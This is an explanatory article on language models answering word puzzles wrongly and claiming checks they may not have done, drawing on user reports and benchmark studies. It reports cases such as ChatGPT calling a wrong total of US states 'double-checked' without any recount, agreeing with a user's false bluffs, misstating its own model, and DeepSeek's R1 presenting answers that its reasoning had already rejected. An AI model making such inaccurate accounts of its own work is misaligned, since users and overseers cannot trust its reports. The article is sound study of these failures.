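# Wrong answers to simple word puzzles, and false claims of checking, in language models

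## The puzzles, the wrong answers and the claims of checking

A constraint puzzle is one whose answer must meet stated rules, such as a fixed length, a limited set of letters or a particular letter in a particular place. Examples include Wordle, Spelling Bee and crosswords. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer short constraint puzzles with a word that breaks the rules or a string of letters that is not a word. In some of these answers, the model also claims to have checked the word against a dictionary or standard usage. The wrong answer and the unfounded claim of checking are separate errors, and a model can make one without the other. Proving that a word is wrong does not show whether the model checked it.

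### A five-letter word that begins and ends with "i"

In *AI Test*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, Steven Taylor asked several chatbots whether any five-letter English word both starts and ends with the letter i. Taylor, a retired professor of political science, had wondered about this during a game of Wordle. The post appears to date from late April 2025.

Taylor called the reply from Microsoft's Copilot "rather unimpressive". ChatGPT's reply included "igloo", "India", "imagi" and "iliwi", with a note that "igloo" was wrong, and Taylor asked why it was there at all. Apple's Siri passed the question to ChatGPT, which gave a different wrong answer. Grok, xAI's chatbot, did better with "Iceni", the name of an ancient British people. Taylor then used an ordinary web search to find three words that Grok had not given, all in Merriam-Webster's dictionary: "Imari", a kind of Japanese porcelain,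 "indri", a lemur, and "issei".

"India" has five letters and begins with i, but it ends with a, so it breaks the puzzle's rule. It is a word, and Merriam-Webster's entry *India* lists it as a place name and as the code word for the letter i.

The answer "imagi" satisfies the rule, but Taylor objected that English has no such word. A fabricated word is a string that a model offers as a word but that no reference dictionary contains. Taylor suspected that "iliwi", which also has the right letters, was another. People can produce such strings too. One reader of the post proposed "Ilini" and later admitted to dropping a letter from "Illini" to make it fit.

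The string i-s-s-e-i meets both conditions. Merriam-Webster defines *issei* as a Japanese immigrant, especially to the United States, and dates its first known use in English to 1937.

Chatbots have shown the same two faults on other puzzles. The Conversation's *ChatGPT struggles with Wordle puzzles* describes a 2023 test of GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a five-letter pattern with e second and l fourth. The intended answer was "mealy". Five of the six responses broke the pattern, including the real words "feral" and "pearl". For a pattern with r second and f fourth, the model proposed "Traff", which fits but is not in any dictionary. Government Technology reports an experiment by Pranav Dixit of the news site Engadget, who asked ChatGPT for every English word that the letters G, Y, A, L, P, O and N can spell. The reply included nonsense strings such as "GLNPAYO" and "YPNL", which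 use only the permitted letters.

Taylor's post records how a few products behaved in one month, and Taylor did not present it as a conclusive test. A few months later, a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) guessed that current systems would do badly at a word puzzle built on the vowel sounds of "AI", but withdrew the guess after trying the puzzle on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. The one quibble was that "iced tea" is cold, not frozen.

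### Which dictionary decides

Everyone who applies the letter rule gets the same result, but people can disagree about whether a string is a word, because dictionaries differ in which words they include and how they print them.

Capital letters cause some of the disagreement. Merriam-Webster and the American Heritage Dictionary both print *issei* in lower case, though Merriam-Webster adds that it is often capitalized. Dictionary.com prints *Issei*. In a game that bars proper nouns, the word would therefore be allowed under the first two dictionaries but might not be under the third. Grok's answer, *Iceni*, would be more likely to fail. Merriam-Webster gives it only with a capital, as the name of the people who revolted against the Romans under Boudicca, and Taylor also took it for a proper noun. Taylor's question did not exclude proper nouns, but if it had, the best of the chatbot answers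 would have been wrong.

The rest of the disagreement is over which words to include. Taylor's search also found "iambi", the plural of "iambus", but Taylor could not find it or "imshi" in Merriam-Webster. Merriam-Webster's *iamb* gives the plurals as "iambs" and "iambuses", although writers on verse do use "iambi". Green's Dictionary of Slang's *imshee!* records "imshi" as a variant spelling of an Arabic word for "go away" that troops in the Middle East adopted during the First World War. According to The New World's *Taking a shufti at English slang*, it first appeared in print in 1916, and few younger readers are likely to know it.

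Two references from the same publisher can list different words. Taylor found that a word list on Dictionary.com offered only "iambi" and "imshi" for this pattern, although the site also has entries for "Issei" and *Iceni*. A rule excluding capitalized words from the list would explain both omissions. Merriam-Webster's free online dictionary lacks "Imami", which also fits the pattern, but its page *Imami* refers readers to the company's paid Unabridged edition, which has the word.

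A claim that a word "is in the dictionary" is therefore incomplete unless it names the dictionary and the edition and, for some words, the rule on capitals. The same is true of a claim that someone has checked a word "in the dictionary".

### How a chatbot arrives at a word

A language model is a program that computes, for a given stretch of text, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word or part of one, that the model processes as one unit, so the model does not receive a word as a row of letters. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Training sets the probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model to fit a very large body of text, which normally includes dictionary pages, word lists and discussions of word games.

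Many recent models write a reasoning trace before the final answer. In the trace, the model works on the problem, for example by trying a candidate word, spelling it out and discarding it. A reflection is a passage in the trace where the model reconsiders or checks something it has already written. Users may see the whole trace, a summary of it or none of it.

A chatbot consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes prompts to the model and runs its tool calls. A tool call is a logged request by the model to an outside program, such as a search engine, a dictionary or a code runner. The model writes the request in a set format that the harness recognises. The harness then runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. The available tools depend on the product and its settings, so the same model may have access to a dictionary in one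 application but not in another.

Without such a tool, a model can recall what dictionaries tend to contain but cannot consult one. This matters most for rare words. Recall may be enough to establish that "India" is a word, but it is a poor guide to whether Merriam-Webster's free dictionary, as opposed to the paid one, has an entry for "Imami". Telling a model to use dictionary words does not give it a dictionary to check. Government Technology reports that ChatGPT's results did not improve when Dixit specified that the words had to be in the dictionary, and that Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI did no better.

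A language model generates the sentence "I checked this in a dictionary" token by token, just as it generates the answer the sentence refers to. Nothing in that process requires a lookup to have taken place. Training may make such claims accompany real lookups more often or less often, and how often they do has to be measured.

### Claims about the answer and claims about the process

A verification claim is a model's statement that it has checked, confirmed or looked up something, such as "I looked up issei in Merriam-Webster." It is a claim about a process rather than an answer. Anyone can open the dictionary to test the answer, "Issei is in Merriam-Webster," but this does not test whether the model looked the word up, because the answer is true or false regardless of what the model did before writing it.

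Taylor's complaint that Copilot and ChatGPT "gave wrong answers as correct ones" is about their answers. Listing "India" as a solution is a false claim that "India" fits, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at that answer. A sentence such as "I have verified each of these" would add such a description.

Users will sometimes be wrong if they treat a correct answer as proof that a chatbot checked it, or a genuine check as proof that the answer is correct. A chatbot might correctly answer "issei" but falsely claim to have looked the word up. It might also look up "India" in an online dictionary and accurately report finding the entry, but its answer would still be wrong, because the lookup established that "India" is a word and the puzzle depended on its last letter.

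Claims of checking also differ in how specific they are. A model's claim that it found a word in a named dictionary is false if that dictionary has no entry for the word. "Checked against standard usage" names no book, list or page, and it is hard to say what would have to happen for it to be true.

### What may lie behind "I checked"

A model that says it checked a word may have made a tool call. If it did, the harness's log holds the request, including the word and the program that received it, and the result. The log shows that a lookup happened and when. It's also worth comparing the logged result with the claim, because a model can misread a real lookup. This would be the case if a model searched Merriam-Webster's free site for "Imami", received the page that refers readers to the paid edition, and reported that the site confirmed the word. A link or a dictionary's name in the answer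 is weaker evidence than the log, because a model can write either from memory.

The check may instead appear in the answer itself, where the model spells out a candidate letter by letter and compares it with the rule. The note about "igloo" in ChatGPT's reply to Taylor is a rudimentary example, in which the model proposed the word and then rejected it. The transcript records the check, so a reader can repeat it. However, a written check covers only the properties it tests. Spelling out i-m-a-g-i confirms that the letters fit, but not that the string is a word.

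A model may also have done its checking in a reasoning trace that the user cannot see. The full trace is then the record of that checking, and the company running the model may hold it. Some products display a summary. In a forum thread, *Fess up... Have you used AI deliberately?*, a user copied out what Google's Gemini displayed during about 30 seconds of work on a cipher. The text, headed "Summary", described building a table of possible letter substitutions and testing guesses at particular words. Such a summary is some evidence of what the trace contained, but a reader cannot tell from it what was left out. A full trace can contain a genuine check of the letters, but a sentence in it about consulting a dictionary is only another verification claim unless a tool call goes with it.

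Finally, the model may not have checked at all. Showing this requires complete records, and which records are needed depends on the claim. A full tool log with no lookup in it is enough to refute "I looked it up in Merriam-Webster". The log alone can't refute "I checked the letters", because the model could have done that in the trace. If the trace contains no such check either, the claim is doubtful but not disproved, since the computation that produces each token leaves no written steps.

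A verification claim is false if the record shows that the model did not do the check it said it did. The claim is unsupported if the available record neither shows the check nor rules it out. Chat users usually see little besides the answer, so they can't tell a hidden check from a missing one. Most of the claims they see are therefore unsupported, though some may be true.

### Why word puzzles suit measurement

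Whether a chatbot can name a five-letter word has little practical importance, but such puzzles are useful to researchers because their rules are exact. A short program can test an answer's length and letters and look it up in a fixed word list, so researchers can score thousands of answers without an expert judge. The list also gives them every correct answer in advance, so they can count the words a model missed as well as the ones it got wrong. The choice of list affects the score, as "Iceni" and "iambi" show, so researchers have to settle on a list and a rule on capitals before they start counting.

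Readers can follow the results without special knowledge. Anyone who can spell can see that "India" ends in "a", whereas finding an error in legal or medical advice may take a specialist.

A program that tests answers cannot verify a model's claim that it checked them. The evidence for that is in the tool log and the reasoning trace. Such claims are still easier to study in these puzzles than in open-ended tasks, where "I checked" could mean almost anything. A puzzle like Taylor's has only two things to check, the letters and whether the word is in a dictionary, so an investigator with access to the log and trace knows what to look for.

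## Cases reported by users

People who post a chatbot's mistakes online usually have only the conversation, as a screenshot, a recording or a transcript.

The early reports are mostly about wrong answers. In the 2023 Wordle test in The Conversation, most of GPT-4's own answers broke the pattern, but a program it wrote for the same pattern found 48 words. In 2024, chatbots answered Dixit's Spelling Bee question with nonsense strings, and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington blamed the chatbots' design, according to Government Technology. In several reports from 2025 and 2026, the chatbot also described checking its answer.

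### A "double-checked" total

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, a Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT how many US states have an R in their names. The answer is 21: Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Maryland, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. The table compares each reply in the exchange, taken from Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, with that list.

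| The reporter's message | ChatGPT's reply | Compared with the state names |
|---|---|---|
| How many states have an R? | 21, with a list that includes Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota | The total is right, but none of those three has an R |
| Why is Minnesota on the list? | Minnesota has no R, so the correct total is 20 | Right about Minnesota, wrong about the total |
| Why is Vermont on the list? | Vermont has an R and stays, and the total is still 20 | Right about Vermont, wrong about the total |
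| Vermont has no R | Agrees | Wrong: R is the third letter |
| Oregon has no R | Agrees, citing a letter-by-letter check | Wrong: R is the second letter |
| A question hinting that Alaska has an R | Alaska has none, and the "clean, double-checked total" is 18 | Right about Alaska, wrong about the total |
| Alaska has an R (twice), then "you're wrong" | Alaska has none, but earlier lists missed Missouri, Washington and Wisconsin | Right about Alaska; Missouri has an R, but Washington and Wisconsin do not |

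Subtracting one each for Minnesota, Vermont and Oregon from 21 gives 18. Minnesota did not belong on the list, but removing it should not have lowered the total, because 21 states do have an R in their names. If the first list had 21 names and at least three were wrong, it must also have left out at least three states that belonged there, which a correct recount would have shown.

Before the question about Minnesota, ChatGPT recommended counting by writing out all 50 state names, scanning each for the letter, marking the matches and double-checking the tricky ones. After the first question about Vermont, it offered to recheck the list from scratch. The reporter did not accept, and none of the replies that Gizmodo quotes contains a recount. ChatGPT's claim to have "double-checked" its false total is therefore unsupported. It could have recounted without showing it and made a mistake, but repeated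 subtraction from its earlier total would also give that number.

The reply about Oregon is more specific because it gives the result of a letter-by-letter check. In such a check, the r comes up at the second letter. In the reply about Alaska, ChatGPT did write out the letters, and its answer was correct.

GPT-5 probably did not lack the state names. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination* reports that in the same month GPT-5 produced a perfect list of the states with their capitals and areas.

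Other chatbots also got the reporter's question wrong. Grok counted 24 states and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 40. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 34, but when the reporter asked for the names, it listed 22, the correct 21 plus Wyoming. Without being asked, it then listed states with more than one R and said that 16 states had two, though only North Carolina does.

### Checks that readers can repeat

In autumn 2025, users of a ChatGPT forum found that the chatbot had trouble saying whether any team in the NFL, the American football league, has a name that does not end in "s" (none does). Landymore's *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question* describes a reply that one of them posted. ChatGPT said there were two such teams and named the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, noting beside each that it ends in "s". It then said it would proceed carefully, named the Washington Commanders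 and the Chicago Bears, and rejected both. Several paragraphs later it promised the correct answer "for real this time" but listed three more teams that end in "s", and it never reached the right answer.

The checks in this reply are real, and the ones that Landymore quotes are correct. But ChatGPT kept looking for two teams after rejecting every candidate it tried, whereas a systematic check would have gone through the league's 32 teams once and stopped. Phrases such as "let me do this systematically" promise a check rather than claim that one was done, but they could give a reader the same impression of care.

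A chatbot can also spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a recording of ChatGPT's voice mode. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the recording at length. Husk asked how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT spelled out the word and counted three e's. The e's are the second, fourth, seventh and eighth letters, so there are four. Husk pointed this out repeatedly, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

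Sometimes the false claim concerns text that the model has just written, so a reader can check it without a log. *AI systems still can't count*, a January 2025 Language Log post, describes how several models handled a request for a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". The Chinese model DeepSeek used the first letters instead and claimed that they were the second letters. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model made the same mistake. The more expensive o1 pro got it right after four minutes and ten seconds.

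### Checks that readers cannot see

One user described in a post how a model gave the wrong mean for five numbers. When the user asked it to recheck, the model replied that it had done so and that the result was correct. The error emerged only when the user asked to see the steps. The user concluded that the model had not recomputed anything.

The post doesn't name the model or list the five numbers, and it summarises the conversation instead of reproducing it, so nobody can repeat the test. Even if the summary is accurate, it shows only that the model confirmed a wrong answer. The model could have recomputed the mean and made the same mistake again, in which case its claim to have rechecked would be true.

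Unsupported claims of checking can accompany correct answers too. In an online discussion, another user asked which states have a "d" in their names and posted the reply from Qwen3, a Chinese model running on the user's own computer. The reply correctly listed all ten states and included a claim that the model had verified each name in its standard spelling. The user had found only nine by reading through the names unaided. The posted reply does not show whether the model verified anything, so this claim is also unsupported.

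Well-documented cases in which a chatbot names a dictionary that it did not consult are hard to find. The nearest is from March 2025, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked ChatGPT to trace a chain of definitions from "cat" to "dog" in WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. In the transcript on Harnad's blog Skywritings, *Simulating a Dictionary with ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT agreed to use only WordNet's definitions. It then reported a temporary access problem and promised to retrieve them from another source. It finally supplied general dictionary definitions and told Harnad so. ChatGPT broke its promise but disclosed this, so it did not falsely claim to have consulted WordNet.

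The access problem may have been real. The transcript shows no request to WordNet and no error message, but a link to WordNet's website in the same reply suggests that ChatGPT may have run a web search.

Later in the conversation, ChatGPT offered to build a miniature dictionary and search it for a path between the two words. It reported several failed searches, an inspection of the graph, a series of repairs and finally a path from "cat" through "carnivorous" to "dog". The transcript contains no code, dictionary or graph. ChatGPT may have run a program that the published text omits, or it may have written the progress reports without running anything.

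### What the user's pressure did

In the exchange about the states, the reporter caused some of the errors on purpose. ChatGPT listed Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota before the reporter had objected to anything, so it made those mistakes in answering the puzzle itself. It denied that Vermont and Oregon contain an r only after the reporter bluffed. ChatGPT had put Oregon on its list unprompted, so the later denial is poor evidence that it could not find the r. A valid objection to Minnesota brought the total to 20, and the two bluffs lowered it to 18.

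ChatGPT did not always change its answer when challenged. When the reporter asked why Vermont was on the list, ChatGPT defended including it, and changed its answer only after a flat denial. It kept the same answer about Alaska through several increasingly blunt messages. It named Washington and Wisconsin in a reply to "you're wrong", although the reporter had suggested neither.

In Husk's recording, the user was right and ChatGPT kept disagreeing, so sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, cannot explain that error. Landymore mentions sycophancy as one possible factor in the NFL case, but the user there had expressed no opinion, and the question at most hinted that such a team might exist.

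### The same questions on newer models

Reruns of the questions about states and NFL teams on late-2026 models are also hard to find. The closest thing to a retest is the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which ChatGPT had answered wrongly for so long that it became a standing joke. OpenAI announced, apparently in spring 2026, that ChatGPT could now answer it. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* confirmed this but reported that ChatGPT still found only one r in "cranberry", which has three.

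Some people suspected that OpenAI had given the model a fixed reply to that one question. 9to5Google had no direct evidence of this, and training on a much-discussed example might produce the same pattern. Either way, a correct answer to a famous question reveals little about how the model handles less famous ones.

The "seventeen" recording is more recent, but it does not show what OpenAI's best model could do at the time. ChatGPT told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection did not cause it to do so, and the employee called this a "good point". By the employee's account, ChatGPT had given false information about its model as well as about the letters, and viewers could not have detected the false claim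 about the model from the recording alone.

### What a case can establish

A single authentic transcript is enough to show that a behavior occurs. Gizmodo's exchange shows that ChatGPT can claim to have double-checked a wrong total, and the NFL reply shows that it can test candidates correctly and still maintain a false claim. Transcripts also preserve the exact wording, so researchers know what kinds of statements to look for.

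User reports cannot show how often these failures happen, because people share failures that are funny or alarming and few post a correct list of states. Reports also overlap. Gizmodo's reporter tried the question after seeing a social media post in which GPT-5 had included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Sherwood News quotes what appears to be the same post, so the articles describe two GPT-5 failures on this question, not three.

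Each transcript also shows only one of many replies the model could have given, and it may not be typical, because chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness. Other users who asked about the NFL teams eventually got the correct answer after similar detours. In August 2025, GPT-5 also publicly miscounted letters in "blueberry". A programmer then ran 274 trials of that question on ten models. Most had perfect scores, but one version of GPT-5 was often wrong and sometimes corrected itself partway through a reply.

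A product's name may not identify the model behind a reply. At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a lightweight model with a slower reasoning model, and a program called a router chose between them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had malfunctioned around the launch, when the first complaints about states and berries appeared. Landymore suspects the lightweight model handled the NFL question, but the transcript doesn't show which model replied.

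A model's settings may matter as much as which model is used. *A question that seems simple* reports one user's results from asking models which Brazilian state has no "a" in its name (Sergipe). GPT-5 mini failed without reasoning and succeeded with it, after 13 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned, searched the internet and still added Espírito Santo, which has an "a". The user apparently tried each setting only once, so the results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from luck, but the Gemini result does show that a model can actually search and still get the answer wrong.

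Case reports are weakest as evidence about causes. The way models split words into tokens, the router's choice of a weak model, or training that favours agreement could each have contributed to the reply about Oregon, and the transcript would look the same. Because the model's reasoning is hidden, a reader also cannot tell whether it never checked the letters, checked them badly, or found the r and then deferred to the user. Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary one condition at a time. Repeated trials with complete logs, as in systematic counts of false claims, are needed to estimate how often such replies occur.

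## Benchmarks of word puzzles: how often models fail, and how

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way to score the answers. Because it counts successes as well as failures, it can be used to calculate failure rates, which screenshots cannot. Researchers have built benchmarks from Spelling Bee, crosswords, radio puzzles and riddles. Most score only the final answer and do not record whether the model claimed to have checked it, but several sort the wrong answers by type. One study found that models gave answers they had already ruled out.

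### Precision and recall in a small puzzle

In Spelling Bee, a daily New York Times game, players make words of at least four letters from seven given letters. Every word must contain one particular letter, and letters may repeat. For a list of answers, precision is the share of listed words that the game accepts, and recall is the share of all accepted words that the list includes.

A smaller puzzle might use the letters A, D, I, O and T and require a T in every word. Its setter might accept seven words: "data", "ditto", "idiot", "iota", "tattoo", "toad" and "toot". A model might answer with six: "adit", "ditto", "idiot", "iota", "taddit" and "toad". Four of the model's six words are on the setter's list, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. The model found four of the setter's seven words, so recall is 4/7, or 57%. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and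 R is recall. Here F1 is 0.62. A model cannot get a high F1 by listing only one safe word or by listing every string it can generate.

Of the two rejected words, "adit" is a real word, meaning the entrance to a mine, that this setter happened to leave out, while "taddit" is made up. Both lower precision equally. If the model had removed "taddit" before answering, its precision would have risen to 4/5, or 80%. Its recall would have stayed at 57%, because checking a finished list can remove bad words but can't add the missing "data", "tattoo" and "toot".

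### More missing words than wrong ones

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave seven models 58 consecutive Spelling Bee puzzles from June and July 2025. Five were Qwen3 models of different sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They varied how much text each model could write and whether it wrote a reasoning trace first, which produced 39 configurations, 30 of them Qwen3. In the prompt, they stated the rules, asked for as many words as possible and told the model to include only words it was confident were in standard dictionaries.

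The table gives each model's results at its best setting. A pangram is a word that uses all seven letters.

| Model | Words listed per puzzle | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall of pangrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.4 | 88.8% | 68.0% | 0.761 | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4 | 85.1% | 57.4% | 0.680 | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7 | 79.7% | 23.3% | 0.343 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.6 | 76.8% | 18.4% | 0.289 | 10.5% |

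The models differ much more in recall than in precision. The Times accepts an average of 47 words per puzzle, so GPT-5-mini typically left out about 15 of them and added about four that the game rejects. Qwen3 32B left out about 36 and added two or three. A user would probably get the opposite impression, because the list shows wrong words but not missing ones.

The set-up may explain part of Qwen3's low recall. Tuck and Verma ran the Qwen3 models with a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a token less likely once it has appeared. This could have made the models less likely to copy words from their reasoning traces into their answers. The other two models ran with their makers' default settings.

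### What the rejected words were

Tuck and Verma looked up every rejected word in a combined list of 259,404 English entries to separate real words from fabricated ones. Among the distinct words the game rejected, 64.6% of GPT-5-mini's were real English words, such as "chine", "milt" and "adit", compared with 13.3% of Qwen3's and 17.0% of Haiku's. These figures are minimums, because the list lacks some old and specialised words.

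Part of the gap between 64.6% and 13.3% comes from whether the models reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini always did, but the figures for Qwen3 and Haiku include runs without a reasoning trace, in which both were much less accurate.

GPT-5-mini still fabricated words. About 29% of its 834 rejected answers across 174 lists were missing from the reference list, an average of one or two apparent fabrications per list. Haiku averaged nine or ten per list across its runs with and without reasoning. Both models were given the instruction about standard dictionaries, so the result fits Dixit's experience that such an instruction does not stop a chatbot from inventing words.

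### Did the models really never use a forbidden letter?

Tuck and Verma report that, in every configuration, all words in the final answers used only the seven permitted letters. They conclude that models are flawless at checking whether a letter is allowed but have difficulty finding words.

The paper's appendix describes a program that compared each generated word with the puzzle's letters, but does not state whether an earlier step had already removed words that broke the rules. If one had, the count of rule-breaking words would be zero however often the models produced them.

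Other numbers in the paper give some reason for doubt. Without a reasoning trace, the smallest Qwen3 model gave no accepted word on about half of the puzzles and averaged only 2.9 words per puzzle, although the prompt asked for as many as possible. It would be surprising if a model that weak never broke the letter rule. A filter would explain both the short lists and the absence of violations, but the lists could also be short for another reason, such as the model stopping early. Tuck and Verma have published their validation code, so other researchers can check this.

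If there was a filter, it would also have raised the models' precision figures, because they would cover only the words that passed it.

### Common words that models miss

The Times provides success rates from 10,000 players per puzzle, so Tuck and Verma could compare the words that people and models miss. The rank correlation between human difficulty and a model's misses was modest, ranging from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty.

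Some of the words that models missed most often were easy for people. About 91% of players found "data", while the models found it 6% of the time. For "loll" the figures were 83% and 2%, and for "acai" 84% and 3%. "Papa", "nana", "ammo" and "illicit" followed the same pattern. The human rates may be somewhat inflated, because players can look at hints that give the starting letters and lengths of the remaining words.

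Haiku and GPT-5-mini also missed these words often, so weak models don't explain the averages, even though most of the configurations were Qwen3. "Loll" was an answer in three puzzles, for a total of 117 attempts, and a miss rate of 98.3% means that only two succeeded. Haiku and GPT-5-mini made 27 of those attempts, so they missed the word at least 25 times. By the same reasoning, they missed "data" in at least 33 of 45 attempts.

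Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour letter sequences typical of English and pass over even familiar words with doubled or repeating letters, but their experiment did not test this hypothesis. Among the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens in a word made no difference after accounting for its length, so tokenization alone does not explain the misses.

Longer words were harder for both people and models, but far more so for the weaker models. People's success rate was about 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven or more letters. For models, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to more than 71, so a puzzle that people find easy may still be hard for a chatbot.

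### What a reasoning trace changes

Reasoning before answering, which the developers call thinking mode, improved the results of every model that Tuck and Verma could test with and without it. Precision rose more than recall each time, though only slightly more for the largest Qwen3 model.

| Model | Gain in precision (percentage points) | Gain in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.4 | 8.0 |
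| Qwen3 8B | 30.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.7 | 14.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 20.8 |

Haiku's lists shrank from 37.5 words per puzzle to 30.4, while its F1 nearly doubled. This is what one would expect if the model used its trace to discard bad candidates, as with "taddit". If so, the models did some real checking before they answered. However, Tuck and Verma inferred this from the answers and did not read the traces, so better first guesses could also have contributed.

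GPT-5-mini and Haiku kept improving up to the largest reasoning allowance, but Qwen3 14B got worse as its allowance grew. The 30B model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, scored an F1 of 0.058 with the smallest allowance and 0.310 with the next.

### Answers that a model had already rejected

A model can also check a candidate answer, find that it fails and submit it anyway. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, early 2025) documented this with ReasoningWeekly, a benchmark of 594 puzzles that the American radio network NPR set its listeners as weekly challenges. Most involve wordplay and have one answer or very few. The researchers counted a reply as correct if it contained every phrase of the official answer.

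OpenAI's o1 scored 61%, the best result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45% with extended reasoning and 18% without it. DeepSeek's R1 scored 36%, against 11% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek built it from. These models are now old. R1's reasoning traces are public, so the researchers could compare its reasoning with its answers.

R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles, and Claude did so on 18. One puzzle asked for an eight-letter word of three syllables with an i in each syllable but no i sound. The answer is "daiquiri", which 500 listeners found. In its trace, R1 considered "stirrup", noted that it has only two syllables, and settled on "queueing", which it called "a stretch". In its reply, R1 presented "queueing" as the word that fits and defended it with a syllable-by-syllable breakdown, but acknowledged further down that the answer was a stretch.

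In another case, R1's reply gave no warning that its search had failed. The puzzle asked for a five-letter word of two syllables that gains a syllable when its middle letter changes to the one before it in the alphabet. R1 tried "cabin" and "bread" in its trace, rejected the results and gave up. Its reply then offered "penne" and "penné", a pair that appears nowhere in the trace, with the statement that the change "fits the criteria". The middle letter should have changed from n to m, but it is n in both words.

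Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the 142 cases ended with an answer that the trace had ruled out, so the figure does not measure how often that error occurs. The examples show that a model can check an answer in its trace without telling the user the result, so even a true "I checked this" may not support the answer.

R1 could usually recognise a correct answer even when it had failed to produce one. The researchers showed it pairs of replies, one correct and one incorrect, for 242 puzzles, and it picked the correct one 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 69 puzzles that R1 had never solved but o1 had, it picked correctly about 96% of the time. Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, because the wrong reply may have an obvious flaw, so these figures probably overstate how well R1 could check its own work.

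On 50 puzzles, R1 also reached the 32,768-token limit in at least one attempt before finishing its reasoning. In one reply, it proposed and retracted answers 58 times.

### Connections, crosswords and newer collections

Scores for later models on ReasoningWeekly are hard to find, and so are 2026 results on Connections and crosswords. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is much larger, with 23,777 human-written puzzles whose answers a community of solvers has verified.

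In Connections, another New York Times game, players sort 16 words into four groups of four. *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, tested models on 436 of these puzzles with three different prompts. By January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had scored 87.1. The smaller o1-mini scored 42.2, and GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace before answering, scored 27.9. The best model thus solved most of the puzzles, but these results are almost two years old and are weak evidence about current models.

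In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,000 clues from New York Times crosswords, along with the length of each answer. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tried, answered 41.2% correctly, and 16.9% of its answers had the wrong number of letters, a kind of error that counting the letters would have caught. On a set of British cryptic clues, which rely on puns and anagrams, it answered 18.7% correctly and got the length wrong 26.2% of the time.

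Letters from crossing words helped considerably. When the researchers filled in half of the letters, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the New York Times clues rose to about 76%. They then wrote a search program to enforce the rules of the grid instead of relying on the model to do so. The program collected the model's suggestions, discarded those that clashed, and asked again using the letters that remained. Together, the program and the model solved full New York Times grids with 93% accuracy.

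### Familiar riddles with altered wording

Models also give wrong answers when a puzzle resembles one they remember. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) took 25 well-known puzzles, which the leading models solved almost perfectly, and added 149 variants with different answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and GPT-4o 30%, and the models often repeated the solution to the original puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version only five people take an egg, so subtraction is enough. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while 100 people scored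 50.5% and 80.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, so the weakness varies between models. The better a model could recite an original riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered one, which supports the view that memory interfered. None of the nine models used a thinking mode, and the gap between o3 and GPT-4o in the earlier study suggests that reasoning would have improved their scores.

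### Many rules at once

Word puzzles have few rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured what happens as rules are added, by giving 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve rules each. A task might ask for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter e, has exactly three paragraphs and uses no word longer than eight letters. Programs checked whether the models followed each rule.

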